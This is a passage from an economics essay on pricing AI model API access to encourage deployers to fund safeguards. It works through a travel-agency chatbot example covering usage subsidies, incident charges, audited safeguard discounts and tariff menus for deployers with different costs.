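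In Corrao and colleagues' theory, buyers use the product themselves, while the agency passes it on to travellers and decides how much to spend on safeguards. The argument about faking still applies. In the running example, a price of zero leads to $4,000 of safeguard spending and a joint gain of $32,000. That is $5,000 more than pricing at cost, out of a possible improvement of $9,000. The price floor can leave both companies worse off. In the theory, too, every buyer would be better off if the seller could verify use and adjusted its prices accordingly.

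The floor also prevents a larger side benefit from increasing spending on the safeguard. If *φ* rose from 15 to 30 cents, the two companies would together want to spend $49,000 on safeguards, but at a price of zero the agency would still spend $4,000.

Even a price of zero may be too low for API access, because every session costs the provider money. Nobody gains by faking sessions that earn no subsidy, but the agency could use free access for other work, such as translating its brochures, even if the result were worth less than the computing cost. A charge of one cent would discourage the most wasteful uses. It would also reduce safeguard spending to $3,240 and the joint gain to $31,160, which is a modest loss in exchange for that protection.

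### Paying per verified end user

The provider can pay for a session up to what it would cost the deployer to fake one, so the floor is zero only if faking costs nothing. A provider could try to raise that cost by paying per person instead of per session.

Suppose each real customer has four sessions a month, so a subsidy of 10 cents per session is 40 cents per customer. The provider verifies customers by sending a code to their phones, and a fake account that passes the check costs 20 cents a month to maintain. The provider can then pay just under 20 cents per customer, or about 5 cents per session, without making fake accounts profitable. The agency would spend about $9,000 on safeguards, and the joint gain would be $35,000, which recovers $3,000 of the $4,000 lost to the floor. With about 55,000 customers to verify, the checks are worthwhile only if they cost less than about 5.5 cents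 each, including the loss from customers who give up when asked for a phone number.

An API provider normally sees requests that arrive with the agency's key. It can count them and may be able to read them, but it doesn't see who typed them, and the agency could invent any number of customer names. To pay per person, the provider would need evidence that the agency can't produce by itself. Customers could sign in with a provider account, which would put the provider in a similar position to the game company, whose players use the company's own app. But travellers would then have to identify themselves to a company they may never have heard of.

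Requiring users to be human isn't enough either, because the agency could pay people a few cents to open the chatbot and ask about luggage. Google's AdSense, which pays website owners for showing advertisements, has had the same problem. Corrao and colleagues report that its terms count clicks as invalid if somebody paid for them or asked users to make them, even when the users are real.

A payment tied to bookings would be harder to cheat. If one session in 50 led to a paid booking, $5 per booking would equal 10 cents per session, and a fake booking would cost the agency card fees and leave a record of refunds. However, this payment would reward the agency for turning conversations into sales. A safeguard that made the chatbot more honest about cancellation terms might bring in more questions and fewer bookings, and the agency would then lose money by installing it.

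Similarly, if better answers lead existing customers to return more often but attract no new ones, a payment per customer does not rise, even though the provider benefits from each additional session.

### Other work on model pricing

Research on pricing language models has mostly left *φ* out. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) consider a single provider whose only gain from use is the buyer's payment. The efficient price of a token is then its marginal cost, the cost of processing one more token. This is *p* = *ξ* − *φ* with *φ* set to zero.

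The most profitable prices are different, because the provider doesn't know how much each buyer values the model. Bergemann and colleagues sum up a buyer's demand in a number *θ* between 0 and 1, and show that the provider can do no better than offer a menu of two-part tariffs with a price per token of

cost × *θ* / (*θ* − [1 − *F*(*θ*)]/*f*(*θ*)).

Here *F*(*θ*) is the share of buyers with demand below *θ*, and *f*(*θ*) measures how many buyers are close to *θ*. In the paper's numerical example, a token costs the provider 0.125. A buyer with *θ* = 1/2 pays 0.25 per token and an upfront fee of 0.083. The buyer with the highest demand pays 0.125 per token and a fee of 0.708. The provider charges more per token on the small plan so that large buyers won't choose it to avoid the larger fee.

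Replacing the cost with *ξ* − *φ* accounts for the side benefit, as long as the difference is positive. With a serving cost of 5 cents, a side benefit of 3 cents and the same doubling, the price would be 4 cents instead of the efficient 2. So a provider that doesn't know its deployers would probably offer most of them a smaller discount than the formula gives, and safeguard spending would be lower.

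*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025, revised March 2026), a later paper by Bergemann and colleagues, derives contracts in which the buyer commits to a budget and spends it on tokens priced at marginal cost. The structure is similar to Oi's solution, since all the profit comes from the commitment rather than the unit price.

Public API prices are simpler than either version. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an explainer from the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE), points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers a flat price per token, without subscription fees or volume discounts. TSE takes this as a sign that providers are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit, and notes that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by about 90% in 16 months. If that is right, adoption is part of *φ*, and the efficient price would be below serving cost. But a flat price can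 include a markup, as the 6.25 cents in the running example does, so flat pricing alone doesn't show how close the price is to cost. Prices may have fallen simply because computing became cheaper.

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) compares how token billing and a fixed price per answer affect the seller's behaviour. Many AI models generate hidden reasoning or several draft answers before replying, and someone has to decide how much to generate. In the paper's model, a firm sells answers to users and buys computing from a cloud company. When users pay per token, extra drafts can increase the firm's revenue, so it may produce too many. When users pay a fixed price and the firm pays for computing time, it prefers to produce as few as possible. Which outcome is better for everyone depends on how much a correct answer is worth. For example, if another draft costs one cent and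 raises the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points, with no extra errors or waiting, it is worthwhile when a correct answer is worth more than 20 cents.

Feng and Stiller measured answer quality and computing use on 106 programming tasks. For the three model deployments with price data, token bills always grew faster than computing costs as the number of drafts increased. A provider paid by the token would therefore have a reason to do more work than necessary. The charge-with-subsidy tariff gives it a reason to do less than necessary. At −$0.10 per session, the provider bears the cost of every extra draft without being paid for it, so it can save money by giving the agency's customers a hastier answer. If it paid the subsidy per token, shorter answers would reduce both its computing costs and the subsidy it owed.

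The provider might also miscount tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a provider can overstate the number of tokens in an answer because the same text can be divided in several ways. "Damascus" might be two tokens or four, and the customer sees only the word. With a negative price per token, the provider would gain by reporting the smaller number. The paper recommends charging by the character, which both sides can count. Characters would be a poor choice for a subsidy, since the agency could earn more by making its chatbot long-winded. Paying per session avoids that problem, and the agency can check the provider's count against its own records.

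## Safeguards that do not increase use and cannot be checked

A session count doesn't record what happened in each session, even if both companies trust the count. If the chatbot misstates the cancellation terms and a traveller loses a fare, the provider still pays the agency for that session. Yu and colleagues leave this kind of harm out of their restaurant model. That is reasonable for phone chargers, which seldom cause harm, but many AI safeguards exist to protect people outside the contract.

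### Adding harm to the formula

Let *h* be the average harm that one session causes to people other than the two companies. Safeguard spending *I* lowers it, so *h* depends on *I*. With *y* sessions, a margin *m*, a side benefit *φ* and a serving cost *ξ*, the joint gain minus the harm is

(*m* + *φ* − *ξ* − *h*)*y* − *I*.

Another dollar of spending brings in *y*′ more sessions and changes the harm per session by *h*′, which is a negative number. To everyone together, that dollar is worth (*m* + *φ* − *ξ* − *h*)*y*′ − *h*′*y*. To the agency it is worth (*m* − *p*)*y*′. The two amounts are equal when

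*p* = *ξ* − *φ* + *h* + *h*′*y*/*y*′.

The first two terms are the charge derived earlier. The term *h* raises the charge because each extra session does some harm. The last term lowers the charge by the harm that another dollar prevents in existing sessions, divided by the number of sessions that dollar brings in. The tariff can reward prevention only through those extra sessions, so the payment for each must be larger when there are fewer of them.

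The term *h* is not in the published model, and the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that *ξ* is 5 cents, *φ* is 15 cents and *h* is 10 cents, so the first three terms cancel. The agency has 140,000 sessions a month, and another dollar spent on safeguards would prevent $1.40 of harm across those sessions.

| Extra sessions per extra dollar | Charge needed per session | Monthly subsidy on 140,000 sessions |
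|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$0.14 | $19,600 |
| 1 | −$1.40 | $196,000 |
| 0.1 | −$14 | $1,960,000 |
| 0 | no charge works | – |
| −1 | +$1.40 | none |

In theory, the provider could recover even the $1,960,000 through the fixed fee. But the agency's chatbot has a margin of only $14,000 a month before it pays the provider, so the agency would have to agree to a fee of nearly $2 million and rely on the subsidy to cover it. The agency would also earn $14 from every session it faked.

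In the last row, the safeguard drives customers away, and the formula gives a large positive charge. The agency would then lose $1.30 on every session, so it would pay for anything that reduced the number of sessions, including the safeguard. It could get the same reduction for free by switching the chatbot off at weekends, which would not make the remaining conversations any safer.

A usage-linked subsidy discourages safeguards that reduce use. Suppose a filter that declines legal questions costs the agency $500 a month, saves it $1,200 in refunds and reduces use by 5,000 sessions. At a charge of 5 cents per session, the agency would have earned $250 from the lost sessions, so the filter costs it $750 in total and the agency buys it. With a subsidy of 10 cents per session (a charge of −10 cents), the agency would have earned $1,000 from those sessions, so the filter costs it $1,500 and the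 agency doesn't buy it. The agency stops buying the filter once the subsidy exceeds 4 cents per session.

### How safeguards affect use

Some of the agency's safeguards probably raise use. Loading the current booking conditions into the chatbot makes its answers more helpful, and a quick transfer to staff gives worried customers a reason to start a conversation. Customers are unlikely to notice tests before release or a filter against requests that almost no traveller makes. Identity checks, time limits and refusals to discuss legal questions inconvenience customers and probably reduce use.

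Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published good figures on how filters affect cost and refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers, smaller models that screen conversations for attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted when it announced the results that this rise was not statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

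A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that a new version flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic says this version adds about 1% to computing costs.

At the agency's 140,000 sessions a month and a serving cost of 5 cents each, the 2025 version would add about $1,660 a month in computing and refuse about 530 more sessions. The 2026 version would add about $70 and refuse 70 more. If the agency buys access at cost, losing every session the older version refused would reduce its margin by less than $30. A filter like this leaves use almost unchanged, so a payment per session gives the agency no reason to install it.

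These results may not carry over to the agency's own filters. Anthropic's classifiers look for requests that few people make, while travellers often ask about refunds, so a filter on legal questions would refuse a much larger share of requests. The 0.05% also comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system records what it would have blocked but doesn't block it. This method counts refusals well but can't show whether refused users come back.

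Age checks seem to have a larger effect on use. Roblox, a platform for user-made games, has restricted chat for anyone who has not completed an age check. Its daily users fell from 152 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 144 million at the end of that year and 132 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Outlook Respawn's *Roblox Bets on Safety and Adults Over User Volume* (2026). They fell again to 123 million in the second quarter, according to MediaPost's *Roblox Hits 123M Q2 Users, Struggles To Engage Young Players* (2026).

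Roblox attributes part of the slowdown to the checks, which its *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) says held back growth more than the company had expected. MarketBeat's *Roblox Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* adds that people chatted less and fewer new users signed up on their own. It also says Roblox cut its forecast for the year's growth in bookings (roughly what users spend on the platform) to between 8% and 12%. In the third quarter, bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier. Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) says safety and moderation tools had damaged engagement.

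It is hard to say how much of the decline the age checks caused. Russia banned Roblox in December 2025, the platform could not repeat the success of two hit games from that year, and it changed how it recommends games. Daily users in the first quarter of 2026 were still 35% higher than a year earlier. But even if the checks caused only a quarter of the fall of 29 million users, Roblox would have lost another $72,500 a day under a supplier subsidy of one cent per daily user.

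Character.AI offers conversations with AI characters, so it is closer to the deployers considered here than Roblox, a games platform. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by November 25. Until then it would limit their chat time, starting at two hours a day, Fortune (2025) reported. About 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

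Before banning under-18s from its chatbots, Character.AI had introduced filtered characters, limits on romantic conversations and a tool for parents. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said much of its under-18 user base had left because of these changes, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Speaking before the ban took effect, he said he expected it to make more users leave.

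If those two million young users had ten sessions a month each, a subsidy of 10 cents per session would have paid Character.AI $2 million a month for keeping them. That payment would have worked against the pressure from the lawsuits to stop serving them.

None of these cases isolates *y*′, the effect of one safeguard on use. A deployer could try to measure it by switching the safeguard on for a random half of its customers. But if the safeguard reduced use by 0.38%, two groups of 70,000 would differ by only about 270 sessions, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 370. Small values of *y*′ are therefore hard to estimate. Because the formula divides by *y*′, a provider that believed a dollar brought in 0.2 sessions when it brought in 0.1 would set the subsidy at $7 instead of $14.

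### A worthwhile safeguard that the agency won't buy

Now suppose the agency can pay $5,000 a month to have every answer about refunds checked against the current booking conditions, with a member of staff reviewing the doubtful ones. Customers don't notice, so the number of sessions stays at 140,000. The check reduces the rate of incidents, each of which costs a traveller or somebody else $1,000, from one in 10,000 sessions to one in 50,000.

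The check cuts incidents from 14 a month to 2.8, which saves other people $11,200. That is $6,200 more than the check costs, but the agency pays the whole cost and gets none of the benefit.

A usage subsidy can't change that, because the agency receives the same subsidy and owes the same fixed fee with or without the check. At a charge of −$0.10 it receives $14,000 a month, and at −$1 it receives $140,000.

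### Two tasks and one measure

This is an example of moral hazard, in which a party paid on one measure neglects effort that the measure does not capture. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the classic account. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect creative thinking and writing. In general, incentive pay affects how people divide their attention between tasks as well as how hard they work.

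In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into two tasks. The employer has a measure of the first task only, and pays a fixed amount plus a rate *α* for each measured unit. The best rate is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. *C*₁₂ is the extent to which effort on one task makes the other harder, while *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and *σ*² is the amount of error in the measure.

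The agency's first task is attracting sessions, and its second is preventing harm that doesn't affect the number of sessions. If the provider counts sessions exactly, *σ*² is zero and the denominator is 1. If the tasks also don't interfere with each other, *C*₁₂ is zero and the provider should pay the full value *B*₁, as in the game company's tariff. But if *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is one half, *B*₁ is 10 and *B*₂ is 8, the best rate is 6. If *B*₂ is 24 instead, the best rate is −2, so the provider should charge for growth to leave the agency more attention for prevention.

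These answers depend on who sets the rate. *B*₂ has to include the travellers' losses, and a provider that ignores them would set *B*₂ close to zero and pay almost the full subsidy. The formula also assumes the worker does some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 goes further. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work is finished on time, but not how much attention the contractor gives to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail, and time spent on one task takes time away from the other. The homeowner should then pay a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because even a small bonus would lead the contractor to spend every hour on speed.

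A fixed wage works in this case because the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks. A company is less likely to do this. A flat price with no subsidy would no longer draw the agency's attention away from the refund check, but the agency still wouldn't spend $5,000 a month on the check out of goodwill.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the two tasks compete for staff time. If the agency can hire more people, a subsidy for use neither encourages nor discourages the refund check. If the same few people do both jobs, the subsidy can draw them away from the refund check. For example, an hour spent improving answers might bring in 200 sessions, while an hour spent reviewing refund answers brings in none but saves the agency $12 and travellers $50.

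At a charge of 5 cents, an hour spent on improvement earns the agency $10, so its staff review refund answers instead. At a subsidy of 10 cents, the hour earns $40 and they stop reviewing. They would also stop at any charge below 4 cents. With a side benefit of 15 cents per session, the improvement is worth $40 to the two companies, while the review was worth $62 to the agency and the travellers.

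Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite evidence from the electronics industry, where some firms sold their products through their own employees and others through independent representatives, who typically earn commission. Difficulty in measuring what each person sold was the best predictor that a firm would use its own employees. They also note that manufacturers seldom pay by the piece, and that those that do often monitor quality carefully. This evidence is about sales and factory work, but it suggests that a provider that pays for use also needs a way to reward what the session count does not measure.

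### Charging for incidents

One repair is to make the agency pay for the harm. If it pays $1,000 for every incident, its profit becomes

(*m* − *p* − *h*)*y* − *I* − *l*.

The right charge per session is then *ξ* − *φ* again, regardless of how the safeguard affects use. The term that grew without limit disappears because the agency now benefits directly from prevention.

This works only for incidents that somebody detects. If a share *d* of incidents is detected, the refund check saves the agency $11,200 × *d*, which covers the check's $5,000 cost only if *d* is at least about 45%. If one harmed customer in ten pursues a claim, as in the earlier Air Canada calculation, the check saves the agency $1,120.

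A larger charge can make up for poor detection. If 10% of incidents are detected, a charge of about $4,500 for each detected incident makes the check just worth buying, and $10,000 would reflect the full harm. But the agency's costs then depend heavily on luck. If incidents occur independently, an agency that has bought the check will still be charged in about one month out of four. At a price of 5 cents per session, its chatbot earns $7,000 a month before safeguard costs, which is less than a single $10,000 charge.

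Large charges also give the agency a reason to hide incidents, and it is well placed to do so because customers usually complain to it first. It could avoid the $10,000 charge by refunding a traveller's $1,000 on condition that the traveller tells nobody. It could also delete the complaint and avoid both payments, leaving the traveller without a refund.

In Tsoy's model, the deployer's accident costs act as an incident charge. If accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, and deployers do their own safety work, the amount of data they want rises with the square root of the accident cost. Deployers that pay for only 45% of the harm from their accidents would then have about 67% as much safety data as those that pay for all of it, and deployers that pay for 10% would have about 32% as much. Imperfect detection weakens the incentive here without removing it, because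 a deployer can buy a little less safety data, whereas the agency has to buy the whole refund check or none of it.

Tsoy finds that higher fines increase safety investment but reduce the profits from using AI, and so might slow its adoption. A fine set by law would apply whichever model a deployer used, but if only one provider charged for incidents, deployers could avoid the charge by switching to a competitor.

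### Discounts for attested safeguards

The provider could also pay for the safeguard itself. The agency would formally declare that the refund check is in place and get a discount on every session in return. Covering the $5,000 cost over 140,000 sessions would take a discount of about 3.6 cents per session. If the price was 5 cents, the agency would still pay 1.4 cents per session, so it would gain nothing by faking sessions.

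The discount grows with use, but it works even if the safeguard doesn't affect use. An agency without the check loses the discount on all 140,000 sessions. Under the ordinary subsidy, it would lose only the payment on any extra sessions the check brought in.

The right discount is harder to find when deployers differ in size. Suppose the refund check costs every deployer $5,000. A discount of 3.6 cents per session gives a deployer with a million sessions $36,000, but gives one with 50,000 sessions only $1,800, so the smaller deployer won't buy the check. The check prevents 8 cents of harm per session, so it is worth buying for deployers with at least 62,500 sessions, and a discount of 8 cents would lead exactly those deployers to buy it. With a discount of 3.6 cents, deployers with between 62,500 and about 139,000 sessions would not buy the check, even though it would prevent more harm than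 it costs.

However, taking 8 cents off a 5-cent price makes the price negative, and faking becomes profitable again. The provider can avoid this by starting from a price that includes the harm. If the side benefit is 3 cents, the formula *ξ* − *φ* + *h* gives 12 cents for a session without the check and 4 cents with it. The difference is still 8 cents, and neither price is negative.

Somebody still has to pay for the check. With 140,000 sessions, the agency would earn $11,200 a month without the check at the earlier price of 2 cents, and $3,400 with the check at 4 cents. The provider could make up the $7,800 difference by lowering the fixed fee, but it would collect only $2,800 more in charges per session, so it would lose $5,000, the full cost of the check. A provider would accept this if it expected to share the liability for incidents, or if it cared about travellers for other reasons.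 The side benefit from use gives it no reason to accept, because the check adds no sessions.

### Audits

An attestation costs nothing to sign. At a discount of 5 cents, an agency could collect $7,000 a month, skip the refund check and save $5,000. Suppose the provider audits the agency with probability *a*. An agency that fails loses its discount of *sy*, where *s* is the discount per session, and pays a fine *F*. The honest agency makes *sy* − $5,000 from the scheme and the dishonest one makes (1 − *a*)*sy* − *aF* on average, so honesty pays if

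*a*(*sy* + *F*) ≥ $5,000.

The table gives the lowest probability that works, and the average monthly cost of auditing if each audit costs an invented $2,000:

| Discount per session | Fine | Audit probability needed each month | Average audit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.036 | $0 | 99% | $1,984 |
| $0.05 | $0 | 71% | $1,429 |
| $0.05 | $20,000 | 19% | $370 |
| $0.05 | $93,000 | 5% | $100 |

If the discount is just large enough to cover the check, the provider would have to audit almost every month, because a dishonest agency that gets caught loses little more than it saved. Fines reduce the number of audits needed, but a $93,000 fine is more than the chatbot earns in a year when the agency buys access at cost, and a small agency might be unable to pay it.

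The provider could also save on audits by checking past records. An agency that cheats for a year saves $60,000. If one audit could cover the whole year and recover all $84,000 of the agency's discounts, the provider would still need a 71% chance of auditing it, but each year instead of each month.

All this assumes that the auditor can tell whether the safeguard is in place. Tsoy makes the same assumption about regulators and lists it as a limitation. In the model, regulators audit perfectly and back the audits with large enough fines.

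The provider's own logs would be the easiest evidence to get, and they could show whether the agency includes the current booking conditions in its requests. The provider could also require the agency to attach certain data to each request and check the data automatically, as card networks do with merchants' payments. But the logs would not show a filter that runs on the agency's own computers, or a member of staff reading doubtful answers. Even if the agency ran its check through the provider's model, it could ignore the results.

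The auditor could instead test the chatbot in 100,000 ordinary sessions, which would produce about 10 incidents without the refund check and 2 with it. If the pass mark is five incidents or fewer, an agency without the check passes about 7% of the time and an agency with it about 98% of the time. The test is reliable, but the computing costs $5,000, as much as the check itself.

Testing only the risky questions is far cheaper. If all incidents occur in the 1% of sessions that concern refunds, the auditor can get the same reliability from 1,000 questions about refunds, which would cost $50 in computing. Judging the 1,000 answers would probably cost more.

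Errors in the test raise the number of audits needed. If the test catches a share *q* of dishonest agencies and wrongly fails a share *e* of honest ones, the condition becomes

*a*(*q* − *e*)(*sy* + *F*) ≥ $5,000.

With the refund test and a fine of $20,000, the required audit probability rises only from about 19% to 20%. With a test that failed half of the dishonest agencies and 30% of the honest ones, the required probability would be about 93%. An honest agency would then lose roughly $7,500 a month on average to mistaken penalties, which is more than its discount, so it would leave the scheme.

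The agency might also recognise the test. A thousand refund questions from new accounts with no bookings would look odd, and the agency could have its staff check only those answers. The auditor could avoid this by grading real past conversations, which the agency can't go back and improve. About 1,400 of the 140,000 sessions each month would concern refunds, which is enough for the test.

The provider's logs contain what the model wrote before the refund check. If the model gave a wrong answer and the agency's staff corrected it before the customer saw it, the logs would still contain the mistake, so an honest agency would look just as bad as a dishonest one. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a record of what customers saw, which the agency holds.

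## One tariff for deployers with different costs

The agency also knows what its safeguards cost. The provider needs this information to set the highest acceptable fee, but can't easily get it. Yu and colleagues suggest that when a restaurant's appeal to diners is uncertain, the game company can calculate its average revenue under each possible tariff and choose the one with the highest average. This produces a single tariff for everyone. A provider with many deployers could also offer several tariffs and let each deployer choose.

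Work on AI platforms has not filled this gap. In *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, Xie (2026) models developers who invest in AI agents that run on someone else's platform, but deliberately leaves out private differences between developers.

### Two kinds of deployer

Suppose half of a provider's deployers pay $1,000 for each unit of safeguards and the other half pay $2,000, perhaps because they have no lawyer on staff. They are otherwise all like the travel agency, with a margin of 10 cents per session, a serving cost of 5 cents and a side benefit of 15 cents. A deployer that buys *I* units has 100 + 40√*I* thousand sessions a month. The numbers are again invented. Fees and profits are in thousands of dollars a month, and a deployer that refuses the tariff earns nothing. The example leaves out faked sessions, which are covered later.

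Let *w* be what one more session earns the deployer, which is its margin plus the subsidy. With a unit cost of *k*, its profit before the fixed fee is

*w*(100 + 40√*I*) − *kI*.

The deployer does best by choosing √*I* = 20*w*/*k*, which gives it 100*w* + 400*w*²/*k*.

At the full subsidy of 10 cents, *w* is $0.20. The low-cost deployer then buys 16 units and would pay a fee of up to 36. The high-cost deployer buys 4 units and would pay up to 28. These quantities of safeguards are efficient for the provider and each deployer together. The provider's profit is again just the fee, so if it knew each deployer's costs, it could charge the low-cost deployer 36 and the high-cost deployer 28, and earn 32 on average. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, monopolists in general can collect the whole gain this way, with a two-part tariff tailored to each customer.

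A provider that can't tell the deployers apart has to charge them all the same fee. At a fee of 36, the high-cost deployers refuse and the average profit is 18. At 28, everyone accepts and the average rises to 28, but each low-cost deployer keeps 8 the provider would have liked to collect.

The provider can do better by cutting the subsidy. The highest fee that high-cost deployers will accept is 100*w* + 200*w*², and the provider now also gains 0.20 − *w* from each session. Its average profit is

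20 + 120*w* − 400*w*²,

which is highest at *w* = $0.15. The best single tariff therefore has a subsidy of 5 cents, half the full amount, and a fee of 19.5. It earns the provider 29. Halving the subsidy lowers the average joint gain by 0.75, because both kinds of deployer buy fewer safeguards. But what a low-cost deployer keeps falls from 8 to 4.5, which is worth 1.75 per deployer to the provider.

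### A choice of two tariffs

The provider can do better still by letting deployers choose between two tariffs. One has a fee of 34 and the full 10-cent subsidy, and the other has a fee of 12 and a price of zero per session.

A high-cost deployer would lose 6 on the larger plan, so it takes the smaller one and breaks even. A low-cost deployer on the smaller plan would buy 4 units of safeguards and earn 18 from 180,000 sessions, which leaves a profit of 2 after safeguards and the fee. The provider has to leave the low-cost deployer at least 2 on the larger plan as well, so it can charge at most 34 there instead of 36. This profit is an information rent, which the low-cost deployer keeps because the provider can't tell it from a high-cost one.

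| Tariff | Fee | Subsidy per session | Units bought, low-cost | Units bought, high-cost | Low-cost deployer keeps | Provider's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full subsidy, high fee | 36 | $0.10 | 16 | none (refuses) | 0 | 18 |
| Full subsidy, low fee | 28 | $0.10 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| Best single tariff | 19.5 | $0.05 | 9 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 29 |
| Best menu | 34 or 12 | $0.10 or $0 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
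| Full knowledge | 36 or 28 | $0.10 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 32 |

The menu gives the whole subsidy to the low-cost deployer. The high-cost deployer, which may need help the most, gets no subsidy and buys 1 unit instead of the efficient 4. The provider withholds the subsidy because any improvement to the smaller plan also makes it more attractive to low-cost deployers, and the provider must then lower the fee on the larger plan to keep them there. Adding one cent of subsidy to the smaller plan would raise the joint gain with a high-cost deployer by $380 a month, but would raise the information rent of a low-cost deployer by $420.

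This result depends on the two kinds of deployer being equally common. If a share *h* of deployers has high costs, the best subsidy on the smaller plan is 20*h* − 10 cents per session. When *h* is 80%, high-cost deployers get 6 cents, because few low-cost deployers collect the rent. When *h* is 25%, they pay 5 cents.

The provider could also offer deployers separate menus based on traits it can observe, such as their trade or country. If these traits predicted a deployer's costs correctly nine times out of ten, separate menus would raise the average profit to about 31.3. High-cost deployers in the mostly high-cost group would get a subsidy of 8 cents. The few high-cost deployers in the mostly low-cost group would pay 8 cents per session, because the provider would design that group's menu mainly for low-cost deployers.

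The menu earns the provider the most profit, but the full subsidy with a fee of 28 is better for safeguards because it leads both kinds of deployer to buy the efficient amount. It earns the provider only 2 less per deployer than the menu. A provider that shared liability for accidents, or had promised a regulator to improve safety across all its deployers, might well accept the lower profit.

All these figures assume that a deployer can't buy access from another provider. If another provider sold access at 5 cents a session, a high-cost deployer would earn 5.5 there. Every fee that keeps both kinds of deployer would then have to fall by 5.5, but the best subsidies would stay the same.

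### Limiting use on the smaller plan

On the smaller plan, a low-cost deployer grows to 180,000 sessions, while a high-cost one stops at 140,000. The provider could cap use on that plan to make it less profitable for low-cost deployers to pose as high-cost ones. *Pricing and Selection of Second-Degree Price Discrimination Menus* (Carrasco, 2025) compares menus of two-part tariffs with menus that set a total price for a given quantity. A two-part tariff with a cap combines features of both.

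In the example, a cap of 140,000 sessions doesn't affect the high-cost deployer but cuts the rent from 2 to 1, so the provider's profit rises to 30.5. Because the cap limits the rent, the provider can afford to offer a larger subsidy. The best capped plan allows about 153,000 sessions and pays the high-cost deployer a subsidy of 3.3 cents, which leads it to buy 1.8 units. The provider then earns about 30.7.

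That amount of safeguards would be efficient if the deployer's unit cost were 3 instead of 2. Bergemann and colleagues find the same pattern in their model of an AI provider with two kinds of buyer. The provider gives the efficient amount to the buyer who would gain by posing as the other, and treats the other buyer as if it valued the product less than it does.

Their model also has a case with no information rent. If the buyers care about different tasks and the provider can specify which tasks a plan covers, neither may want the other's plan. For example, a travel agency would have little use for a plan designed around age checks for a games company. The rent in the running example arises because both deployers want the same safeguards and one can buy them for less.

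### The menu with a zero-price floor

If deployers can fake sessions for free, the provider can't pay for sessions, which rules out the larger plan. The smaller plan is unaffected because it already has a price of zero.

With ordinary two-part tariffs, the provider then does best by offering everyone the smaller plan, with a fee of 12 and free sessions. Low-cost deployers buy 4 units instead of 16, high-cost deployers still buy 1, and the provider's average profit falls from 30 to 28. The information rent remains 2 even with only one plan.

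A cap still allows two plans. The provider could charge 12 for up to 140,000 free sessions and 13 for unlimited free sessions. Low-cost deployers would pay the extra 1 to be able to run more than 140,000 sessions, and the average profit would be 28.5. But both plans would have the same price per session, so neither kind of deployer would buy more safeguards than before.

### Fixed costs and size

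So far the deployers have differed in costs but started with the same number of sessions. Differences in the number of sessions don't necessarily create an information rent. Bergemann and colleagues study buyers who differ both in how much they value a task and in how many tasks they have. If the two are unrelated, and a buyer's profit doesn't rise too quickly with the number of tasks, the seller can earn as much as if it knew how many tasks each buyer had. In any case, an API provider can see how many sessions a deployer has.

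A single rate is difficult to set because many safeguards, like the refund check, cost about the same however many people use the product. Suppose such a safeguard costs $5,000 a month, and the provider pays a set rate on every session once it has checked that the safeguard is in place. A deployer with 20,000 sessions a month needs 25 cents per session to cover the cost, while one with 1,000,000 needs half a cent.

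The plain usage subsidy, which rewards only the sessions a safeguard adds, does much worse. If the safeguard raises use by 10%, the small deployer gets 2,000 extra sessions and would have to earn $2.50 on each to cover the safeguard's cost. The large deployer gets 100,000 extra sessions and needs only 5 cents on each, which it already earns when it buys access at cost.

This table compares payments for a verified safeguard under several schemes. The last column includes only deployers whose payment covers the safeguard's $5,000 cost, since the others won't buy it.

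| Scheme | 20,000 sessions | 100,000 sessions | 1,000,000 sessions | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a cent per session | $100 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 25 cents per session | $5,000 | $25,000 | $250,000 | $280,000 |
| Flat grant | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 25 cents, capped at $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 25 cents for the first 20,000 sessions, then half a cent | $5,000 | $5,400 | $9,900 | $20,300 |
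| 8 cents, capped at $5,000 | $1,600 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

A uniform rate either pays the smaller deployers too little to fund safeguards or pays the large one far too much. At 25 cents, the provider would spend $280,000 on safeguards that cost $15,000.

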